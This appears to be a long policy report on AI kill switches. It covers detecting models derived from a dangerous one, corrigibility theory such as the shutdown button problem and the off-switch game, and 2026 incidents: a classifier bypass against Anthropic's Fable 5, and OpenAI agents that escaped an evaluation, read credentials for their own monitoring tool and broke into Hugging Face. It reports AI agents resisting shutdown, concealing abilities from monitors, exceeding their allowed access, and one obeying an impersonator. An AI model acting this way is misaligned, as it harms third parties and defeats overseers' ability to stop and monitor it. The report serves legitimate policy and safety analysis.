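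To make a distilled model, a developer usually starts with an existing base model and adjusts its weights by training it on the answers of another model, the teacher. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues includes distilled models but counts them as relatives of the base model, not of the teacher. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a test could identify models distilled from a dangerous teacher.

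Three papers from 2026 try to identify the teacher that a student model learned from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* tests which of four candidate teachers each of 19 students learned from. It uses the student's base model as a reference, which helps distinguish what the teacher taught the student from what it could already do. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* describes a test that needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. The paper applies the test to models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and that other groups had then trained further. The test picked the documented teacher every time.

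*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) offers some evidence that a teacher model's style can appear in students built on different base models. Two students of OpenAI's GPT models, one built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama, both resembled GPT most closely.

These results are encouraging for an investigator who already suspects a particular teacher. Searching for unknown students is much harder, because it means searching a whole hosting site rather than choosing among four candidates. A resemblance may also have an innocent cause, such as training on web pages that contain another model's writing. Clean examples were hard to find because most leading models may already have learned from one another, so *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* mostly uses teachers and students from different American companies, whose legal terms restrict copying.

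### Why most alarms could be false

A test that is right about nearly every model can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose a hosting site has 2 million public models, of which 1,000 descend from the model under an order. A test detects 95% of descendants and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of the others:

- 1,000 × 95% = 950 descendants found, and 50 missed
- 1,999,000 × 0.1% = 1,999 unrelated models flagged
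- 950 ÷ (950 + 1,999) = 32% of flagged models are descendants

About two-thirds of the 2,949 flagged models would therefore not be descended from the dangerous one, because the base rate is low, with descendants making up only one in 2,000 of all models. The table compares this result with two alternatives. One uses the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, and the other gives every flagged model a second test of the same quality, assuming that the two tests err independently.

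| Test | Models flagged | True descendants among them | Share correct | Descendants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 2,949 | 950 | 32% | 50 |
| 87.8% detection, 1% false alarms | 20,868 | 878 | 4% | 122 |
| First row, then a second test | About 905 | About 903 | 99.8% | About 97 |

Even the first row may be optimistic. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 672 unrelated pairs, and 0.1% of that is less than one pair, so confirming such a low rate would take a far larger benchmark. The 90–95% success rate of Nikolić and colleagues would not carry over to a hosting site either, because 383 of the 531 models in their larger collection were descendants, so any model they flagged was already likely to be one.

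A second test would help less than the table suggests if it made the same mistakes as the first. For example, two tests that compare answers could both be wrong about the same pair of medical models. Comparing weights would be a better follow-up to an output test, and this is possible for public models because anyone can download them. At a threshold of one in a billion, the basic test of Zhu and colleagues would have an expected 0.002 false alarms among 2 million models, but it works only on models with the same layout as the original.

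The base rate also depends on how widely officials search. Suppose they examine only 300 models, from companies big enough to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act, and five of these are descendants. At the rates in the second row, they would find about four of the five and wrongly flag three others. Experts could investigate each of these seven models before anyone issues an order, because there are few enough of them.

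### How much resemblance should count

Lawmakers would still have to decide how closely a derived model must be related to the original to be shut down with it. Shared weights are the clearest basis for that decision, because they show that one model was built from the other, and a court could examine the evidence. A fine-tuned model also starts with everything the original could do, so it is reasonable to suspect that it has the same dangerous ability until someone has tested it.

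But a rule based on shared weights would stop the harmless translation model along with the criminal's version. It would also have to set a minimum share of weights for merged models, and no percentage could reliably show whether the dangerous model's ability had survived. A merge that took a tenth of its weights from that model might have kept all of its ability or none of it.

A rule based on shared outputs would cover distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs and which a rule based on weights misses. A model that can attack power stations is no safer because it learned how from another model. But similar outputs are weaker evidence of descent than similar weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models with similar training data can resemble each other more than a descendant resembles its parent. If most leading models have learned from one another,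 a rule based on outputs could also extend an order meant for one company to much of the industry.

The remaining option is to test whether a model has the dangerous ability, whatever its ancestry. This would classify the criminal's $20,000 version as dangerous and the $40 million translator as safe, which SB 1047's thresholds could not do. It would also cover a model that another company had trained from scratch with the same ability. If officials can test for the danger, they arguably don't need to trace descent. That is right about the grounds for a shutdown, because ancestry alone is a poor reason to switch off a model that careful testing has shown to be harmless.

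Officials could still use tracing to decide which models to test first. If an ability test cost $100 per model, testing all 2 million would cost $200 million, whereas testing the 2,949 flagged models would cost about $295,000. The cheaper search would miss 50 descendants and every independent model with the same ability, but officials could finish it much sooner. They could suspend confirmed descendants briefly while testing them, and release any that passed. If a student were identified only by its outputs, they would do better to test it before suspending it, because the evidence of descent is much weaker.

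Ability tests are also less useful when the problem is a hidden flaw. The incidents covered by the AI Kill Switch Act include a model concealing its abilities or intentions from a monitor. A model derived from one that did this might pass an ability test by concealing its abilities too. In that case, the weights it shares with the original could be the best evidence officials have.

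## Whether a model can be built to accept being switched off

The laws and bills treat shutdown as something a developer does to a model, regardless of how the model behaves. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but an agent that can run code and use passwords might be able to interfere. Since 2015, researchers have asked whether such an agent would have a reason to interfere, and whether engineers can remove that reason.

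An agent might resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. In this research, an agent is a system that chooses whichever action scores highest in its calculations, and it "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that the outcome scores higher. A robot that must fetch coffee scores badly if someone switches it off on the way, so a plan that prevents the shutdown may score better.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

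*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent would at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It would not deceive its programmers, would repair or report broken safety measures, and would preserve the programmers' control when it changed itself or built other agents. Nayebi (2026) says corrigibility is appealing partly because engineers would not first have to specify all human values.

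Soares and colleagues study the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. They want a scoring rule that meets five conditions:

- the agent shuts down when someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent the pressing;
- it has no incentive to cause the pressing;
- any agents it builds also obey the button;
- otherwise it does its ordinary work as well as it can.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its work while the button is unpressed and for shutting down once someone presses it. Suppose the work is worth 10 points and the chance that someone will press the button is 50%. The agent could change that chance to 10% or 90% by deceiving its programmers, but it would lose 1 point if the button stayed unpressed. The table shows its expected score for each choice.

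| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Cut the chance to 10% | Raise the chance to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | **8.4** | 3.6 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the agent's reward for being shut down is too low, it does best by preventing a shutdown, and if the reward is too high, it does best by causing one. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only when that reward is close to the reward for continuing to work, and the two will not stay close because the value of its work changes over time.

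A technique called utility indifference continually adjusts the reward for shutting down to match what the agent would expect to get if nobody pressed the button. The agent then shuts down when told to and won't give up any reward to change the chance of a press, but it also won't give up any to keep its shutdown mechanism working. For example, if it writes software to run the machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight delay to make the machines obey the button.

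The technique also rewards the agent for getting its button pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent calculates an expected score of 10 and builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck so that its programmers would press the button.

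Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception are no better, because they give the agent a reason to look for forms of deception the penalty doesn't cover. They found no rule that met all five conditions. Nine years later, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still called corrigibility an open problem.

### Learning from interruptions

Interrupting an agent that learns by trial and error can also distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for trips outside to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers would rather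 it went out. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will make the best available choice next, even if an operator has just forced it to do something else, so it is already safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, so the operator's interventions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by substituting the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

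These proofs assume that the designers chose the right rewards and that the agent can keep exploring every situation. They also require the button to fail sometimes, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never learns what happens after it. The failures become rarer over time, but for an idealised agent that can learn any predictable environment, the paper's schedule would still leave about 7% of presses without effect after a million steps. No regulator would accept that failure rate in an emergency switch, although a developer might accept it in training.

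Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. A language model's training text may also include descriptions of shutdown, so the model could plan to avoid being switched off even if nobody had ever switched it off before.

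### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give the agent a positive reason to leave its switch alone. Their robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. The human knows the action's true value but makes the wrong choice with probability *p*:

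- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Deferring to a faultless human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Deferring to a human who errs: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 20 × *p* = 8 − 12*p*

Deferring is worth more than acting when 8 − 12*p* is greater than 4, that is, when *p* is below one third. With a faultless human, deferring doubles the expected value, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The paper's main theorem is that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and gains whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

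The incentive weakens as the robot becomes more confident. The next table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure would override a human who makes more than one mistake in 50. This is worrying for emergency powers, because an official acting on incomplete evidence could easily err more often than that. The fixed error rate makes the human look worse than in the paper, which assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. But some people are poor judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler in a driverless car, who should not be given an off switch.

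Engineers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too hesitant to be useful. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn from other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty would not make an agent accept correction of a basic mistake in its goal. They imagine an agent programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure which drug would work best but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

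### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a more general version of the problem in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem and its six assumptions. Five are fairly standard conditions on consistent choice and planning. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The sixth is that tampering with the button affects the agent's score only through the results of the tampering.

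Under these conditions, an agent that can influence the button will leave it alone only if it has no preference between what it expects to happen with a press and without one. Otherwise, it will reliably cause or prevent a press, depending on which outcome it prefers.

Thornley therefore proposes agents that prefer one course of events to another only when both last the same length of time. Such an agent would rather collect five coins than three in a ten-minute run, but it would have no preference between a ten-minute run and a twenty-minute one. It would have no reason to use resources to delay its shutdown or bring it forward.

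Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training rewards an agent for reaching each possible length equally often and for collecting as many coins as it can in the time it gets. The researchers measure evenness in bits. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, the maximum, and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. The agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

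Thorstad objects that this greatly reduces an agent's performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent will always extend the game and collect 100. A neutral agent extends it only half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss in performance may be acceptable for an agent with access to a power grid, but a developer will be reluctant to accept it before its competitors do.

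### Whether real models resemble these agents

The theorems may not describe the models that companies sell, because nobody gives a language model a single explicit score to maximise for as long as it runs. Thorstad argues that even a goal-directed agent could have a goal of respecting people's wishes, among others. He gives the example of his dog, which drops what it has found on a walk when he asks, even though it would rather eat it. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which should lower the agent's estimate of what it would achieve by continuing.

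*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the related argument that most possible goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, on the grounds that this reveals little about the goals a particular agent has. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to connect the argument to training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that models generalise from experience, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

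These are good reasons to doubt that resistance is inevitable, but weaker reasons to think it is rare enough to ignore. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button, and an agent that usually accepts shutdown may not always do so. Thorstad asks only whether agents would resist a shutdown when the alternative is an existential catastrophe, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act also covers much smaller incidents.

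In controlled tests, some leading models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Some researchers take this as a warning about more capable systems, while researchers at the developer Google DeepMind attribute it to unclear instructions, and critics such as Thorstad consider the evidence too weak to predict a catastrophe. Perez (2026) takes a middle position in *The Law of Stop*. He thinks the tests show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common, because the situations are artificial and the models often suspect they are being tested. If unclear instructions are the cause, the problem is easier to fix, but it remains a problem for a switch that relies on the model's cooperation, because people write instructions badly in emergencies.

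### Models that stop too readily

An agent that seeks its own shutdown is a hazard too, since it might cause harm in order to provoke one. Perez describes a proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to make use of this tendency. Conitzer's agent would have shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second. An agent too weak to get past the barriers around its off switch would do the work, while one powerful enough to break through would switch itself off. The plan protects people only if the developer responds by not building anything stronger, and a company might instead reinforce the barriers and restart the agent.

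A more ordinary danger is that an agent obeys the wrong person. Perez cites one that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed him its administrator's powers. If a hospital's agent stopped for anyone who asked, an attacker could disable it with a message. A safe agent would have to check who was giving the order, but each check could also lead it to refuse a genuine order.

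A large penalty for disobedience may not make an agent accept being switched off. If the penalty is a million points and a task is worth two million, the agent does better by disobeying. Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can rule this out for every task. The designer would have to rank obedience above all other goals, however much they were worth, and someone would still have to define obedience. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent constructing a building should stop its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep part of itself running for days to make the site safe.

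### What a compliance test could show

A developer can end a process on its own server without the model's cooperation. Perez points out that a model can act only through its harness, which is ordinary software. Someone who controls the harness can revoke a password or cut a connection regardless of what the model outputs. He concludes that the law should require controls that the agent cannot alter or get around, instead of relying on instructions or training.

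This is the most practical answer to the theoretical problem, and it suits a duty to maintain a switch. It works less well if the agent has access to the systems that run the switch, has copied itself elsewhere or can mislead the people who decide when to use it. The bills' sponsors fear these cases most, and stopping cooperative models does not test whether a switch would work in them.

Auditors could test the controls and the model separately. To test the controls, they could give a team of engineers the same permissions as the agent and ask them to keep its processes running after a shutdown order. Any method that worked would show the developer what to repair. Even if none worked, a more capable model might find one that the engineers had missed.

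Testing the model's own behaviour is harder. Suppose an auditor orders 300 shutdowns and the model complies every time. If the trials are independent and resemble real emergencies, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model resists less than about 1% of the time. A model that resisted once in 10,000 shutdowns would still have a 97% chance of passing, and a service that used it and ended a million agent sessions a day could expect about 100 cases of resistance. A model that detected the tests might also behave differently outside them, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal this.

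Researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a model accepts shutdown and are still proposing new ones, such as *ShutdownMod* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify whether a company must show that its switch works against a model that resists. Because the Act's list of incidents excludes structured testing, a developer that saw its model resist in a test would not have to report it as an incident. Congress could require developers to give such results to the auditor without treating each one as an emergency. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would depend even more on a reliable test, because it treats resistance to shutdown as a mark of superintelligence.

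## What the suspensions and incidents of 2026 showed about using the power

Two developers had to switch off advanced models in the summer of 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Anthropic did so within hours, although it knew of no harm they had done and the order may not have been justified. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had good reason to act, but it took nine days to realise what its agents had done and another nine to stop every version of the main model responsible.

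### How the government took two models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic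 complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's other models kept running.

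The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, according to Just Security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

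Export law fits a hosted model badly. If the order was meant to control the weights, it did not need to cover ordinary customers, who never received them because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. If it was meant to control dangerous answers, banning every answer was excessive unless Anthropic's filters were failing. Remote use of a model may not count as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named the two models but no particular outputs.

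The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company tested eight other models, including a Chinese one, and that all eight could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

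If those tests are right, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could have switched to another model the same evening. But Anthropic was testing its own defence and had an interest in the result. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which also lifted the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees using the model. Rozenshtein had warned that the ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer.

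### Whether this was a full shutdown

Customers lost all access to the two models. But Anthropic kept the weights and gave no indication in its account that it had stopped training. Government researchers tested the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, so some instances were almost certainly still running. The suspension was therefore not a full shutdown under SB 1047, which required the ability to stop both the model and its training. In the terms of the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic terminated user access without stopping inference.

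Rozenshtein calls the result "a global kill switch", which describes the customers' experience well. The episode also shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model from every customer on a Friday evening, including those who use it through cloud companies. But this was an easy test, because the company cooperated, no agent resisted and the weights were not public.

The suspension also went much further than the order required. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. A company could prepare for a similar order by checking its users' passports in advance, but many customers would object. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. That would help stop a known attacker, but it wouldn't help sort hundreds of millions of people by nationality.

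### What the outage cost users

Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic withdrew it. Few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and those that had could return to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for two years would cause much more disruption.

Even so, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The claim is weak evidence of the total harm, but it shows how vulnerable a small company can be when its product depends on one supplier.

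The outage was also very long by the standards of commercial software. A service guaranteed to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for less than nine hours a year. An outage of 18 days, or 432 hours, would equal about 49 years of permitted downtime.

The people who lost Mythos 5 were mostly defending computer systems against attack. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but ended up hurting the defenders. They had no warning or transition period. A warning would be risky if an attacker were using the model, but the government could have let vetted American users keep their access, which it restored two weeks later.

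Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says the episode showed that a foreign government could cut Britain off from an important technology by sending a letter. Some Europeans suspected that they were the order's real target. Christakis rejects this in *The Anthropic episode* and thinks the order was either a reasonable or a disproportionate response to a security problem. Whatever the motive, a British hospital or bank that lost access would need a replacement.

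The smallest customers may find it hardest to prepare. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can afford to use several models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. Smaller companies could reduce the risk by testing their software on a second supplier's model before an emergency. This costs money, and the second model may perform worse, but Legion's complaint suggests that being unprepared could cost more.

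### The breach, from first warning to containment

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, took part. The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report, except for the end of the attack, where it follows Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

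| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on an internal service and reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the internal service | After an alert, staff linked the activity to the evaluation but decided not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
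| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach, and it began containment |
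| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
| 23 July | | OpenAI staff reported that the whole model family was off, and the company locked its weights |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | | OpenAI shut down a checkpoint that it had missed |

Throughout the attack, OpenAI had the technical means to stop its agents, but it did not know they were attacking anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its agents had caused the breach. A legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability would have made no difference that day, because OpenAI already had that capability.

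The agents moved much faster than the investigation, going from a first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator access in under 13 hours. Hugging Face stopped them within two days of detecting the attack, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. The model's role supports the argument by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that defenders need broad access to AI.

OpenAI's best opportunity to prevent the attack came two weeks earlier, on 27 June, when its staff knew that agents were using an internal service in unintended ways but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Companies give agents hacking tests to see what they will try, so the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight.

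Stopping the evaluation that day might not have been enough either. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and then repaired the flaws it had found, but it restarted evaluations two days later. The agents found another way out the next day. A shutdown power therefore needs conditions for restarting as well as for stopping. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no conditions for restarting, whereas Britain's failed amendment on data centres would have required an operator to take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening.

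Better monitoring might have helped more. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its commercial products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but the agents in the evaluation ran without it. The company had also switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It could have let the monitors alert staff without blocking the agents.

CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI after the breach, later launched its own "AI Kill Switch", which stops an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. In the Cybernews article *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the rival company Mitiga said the difficulty was knowing which agent to stop in time, and OpenAI's experience strongly supports him.

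The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not say that the agents disabled the tool, and an alert from it helped expose them. But an agent with those credentials might be able to stop its overseers from seeing what it does, so developers should keep the shutdown switch and monitors on systems that agents under test cannot reach.

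### What OpenAI stopped, and who could check

OpenAI's response was voluntary, and it came closer to a full shutdown than Anthropic's suspension did. By 25 July the company had stopped training and inference for the research model and the models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps cover everything in SB 1047's final definition of a full shutdown.

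The shutdown was limited to that family of models, so OpenAI's commercial products stayed on sale, including GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running it had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the commercial version had safeguards that the test version lacked. A government official might have been less willing to accept this argument. Ordering a shutdown that included GPT-5.6 Sol would have affected far more people than shutting down the research model, which only a few OpenAI staff used.

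The missed checkpoint is the best evidence so far of how hard it is to stop every copy. OpenAI controlled the machines and, with the press watching, had every reason to be thorough. On 23 July its staff reported that the whole family was off, but six days later they found another version. If the company had been under a federal order and confirmed compliance that day, it would have made a false statement in good faith. An auditor working from the same list of models could easily have made the same mistake.

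OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done, and they published 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates include the attack, but not the decision of 27 June or any of the containment. OpenAI (2026) says that it also used CrowdStrike to check key findings and that its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. The company does not claim that any of them verified that every copy had stopped.

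OpenAI also decides when to restart the models. It says it will consider each use separately and set conditions on the network, monitoring and prompts. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them.

### Whether the breach would count under the AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). The drafters therefore probably did not have this case in mind when they wrote the exclusion, although the sponsors cited the breach ten days later as a reason to pass the bill.

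The bill's wording favours OpenAI, because its agents were working on set tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation throughout the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Lieu could reply that a test is no longer red-teaming once it is out of control, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the evaluation was another kind of structured testing. The bill treats red-teaming as only one kind and does not require the others to be controlled.

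On the other side, the exclusion covers only what happens inside a test, and the damage happened on the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test. A judge might doubt that Congress meant to exempt a real attack on a bystander just because it began as an exercise. Rep. Ted Lieu's office wrote in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that a human who had done the same would have committed a felony.

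Some of the earlier misbehaviour happened during training runs, which are not tests. In May, for example, an agent in training tried to reach the internet after OpenAI accidentally gave it an impossible task. The exclusion would probably not exempt a company from reporting that incident.

OpenAI could also argue, less convincingly, that it never lost control in the bill's sense because the agents were pursuing the goal it had given them, to solve the evaluation. But the bill's examples of lost control include getting around a monitor and changing safety restrictions without permission, so an agent's methods can count too. The fact that the research model was unreleased would not help OpenAI much either, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, also took part.

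A court could accept either reading of the exclusion, but OpenAI's fits the wording more naturally. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a test affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test. Tests that stayed inside a developer's own systems would remain exempt.

Even with that change, the bill's reporting duty would have done little to prevent the attack. If the 15 days had started when staff investigated the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack began. If they had started on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. A much shorter deadline for agents that escape their test environment would be more useful.

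### Measures short of a shutdown

Anthropic and the government ended the June dispute with the kind of graduated measures that the AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, answers as a backup. In effect, Anthropic disabled one capability while customers kept the rest of Fable 5.

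The stricter classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the model performed worse after its return. The classifier may be part of the reason. But having an occasional request sent to an older model is much better for a programmer than losing access for 18 days.

The government could probably have started with something similar. Anthropic needed time to train a precise classifier, but its existing ones already blocked many requests that were only slightly suspicious. The company could have made them stricter that evening and sent nearly all cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8 until it had a better solution.

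The same measures would have been less useful against the July attack.

| Measure | Fable 5 in June | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slows every customer but leaves the bypass open | Slows the attack and gives staff more time to notice it |
| Disabling a capability | Blocks the bypass and some harmless work | Defeats the purpose of the test, which was to measure that capability |
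| Reverting to another model | Lets most customers keep working | Unsafe with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also joined the attack |
| Full suspension | Stops harmless use as well | Stops the attack with little harm to customers |

Throttling AI agents helps only if someone is monitoring them. If OpenAI had cut its agents to a quarter of their speed, and the attack had slowed in proportion, the agents would have taken about 52 hours instead of 13 to gain administrator access at Hugging Face. OpenAI would still have been too late, because it took nine days to discover the attack. When an agent is already inside another company's network, a complete stop is the right first step, and for an unreleased model it also has few drawbacks.

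Rasser proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow bypass of safeguards would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and a moderate risk of misuse would lead to restricted access and better logs. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the government could impose temporary restrictions. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

This scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself, because Anthropic would have put the bypass at the bottom and Sacks near the top. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create an independent agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours, order a temporary remedy and publish its findings within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

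His agency would build on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and has done more than 40 evaluations. With that experience, the center might be able to check one specific claim in three days. That would have been quick enough in June, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in about three days, so a developer would still need to be able to act without waiting for the government.

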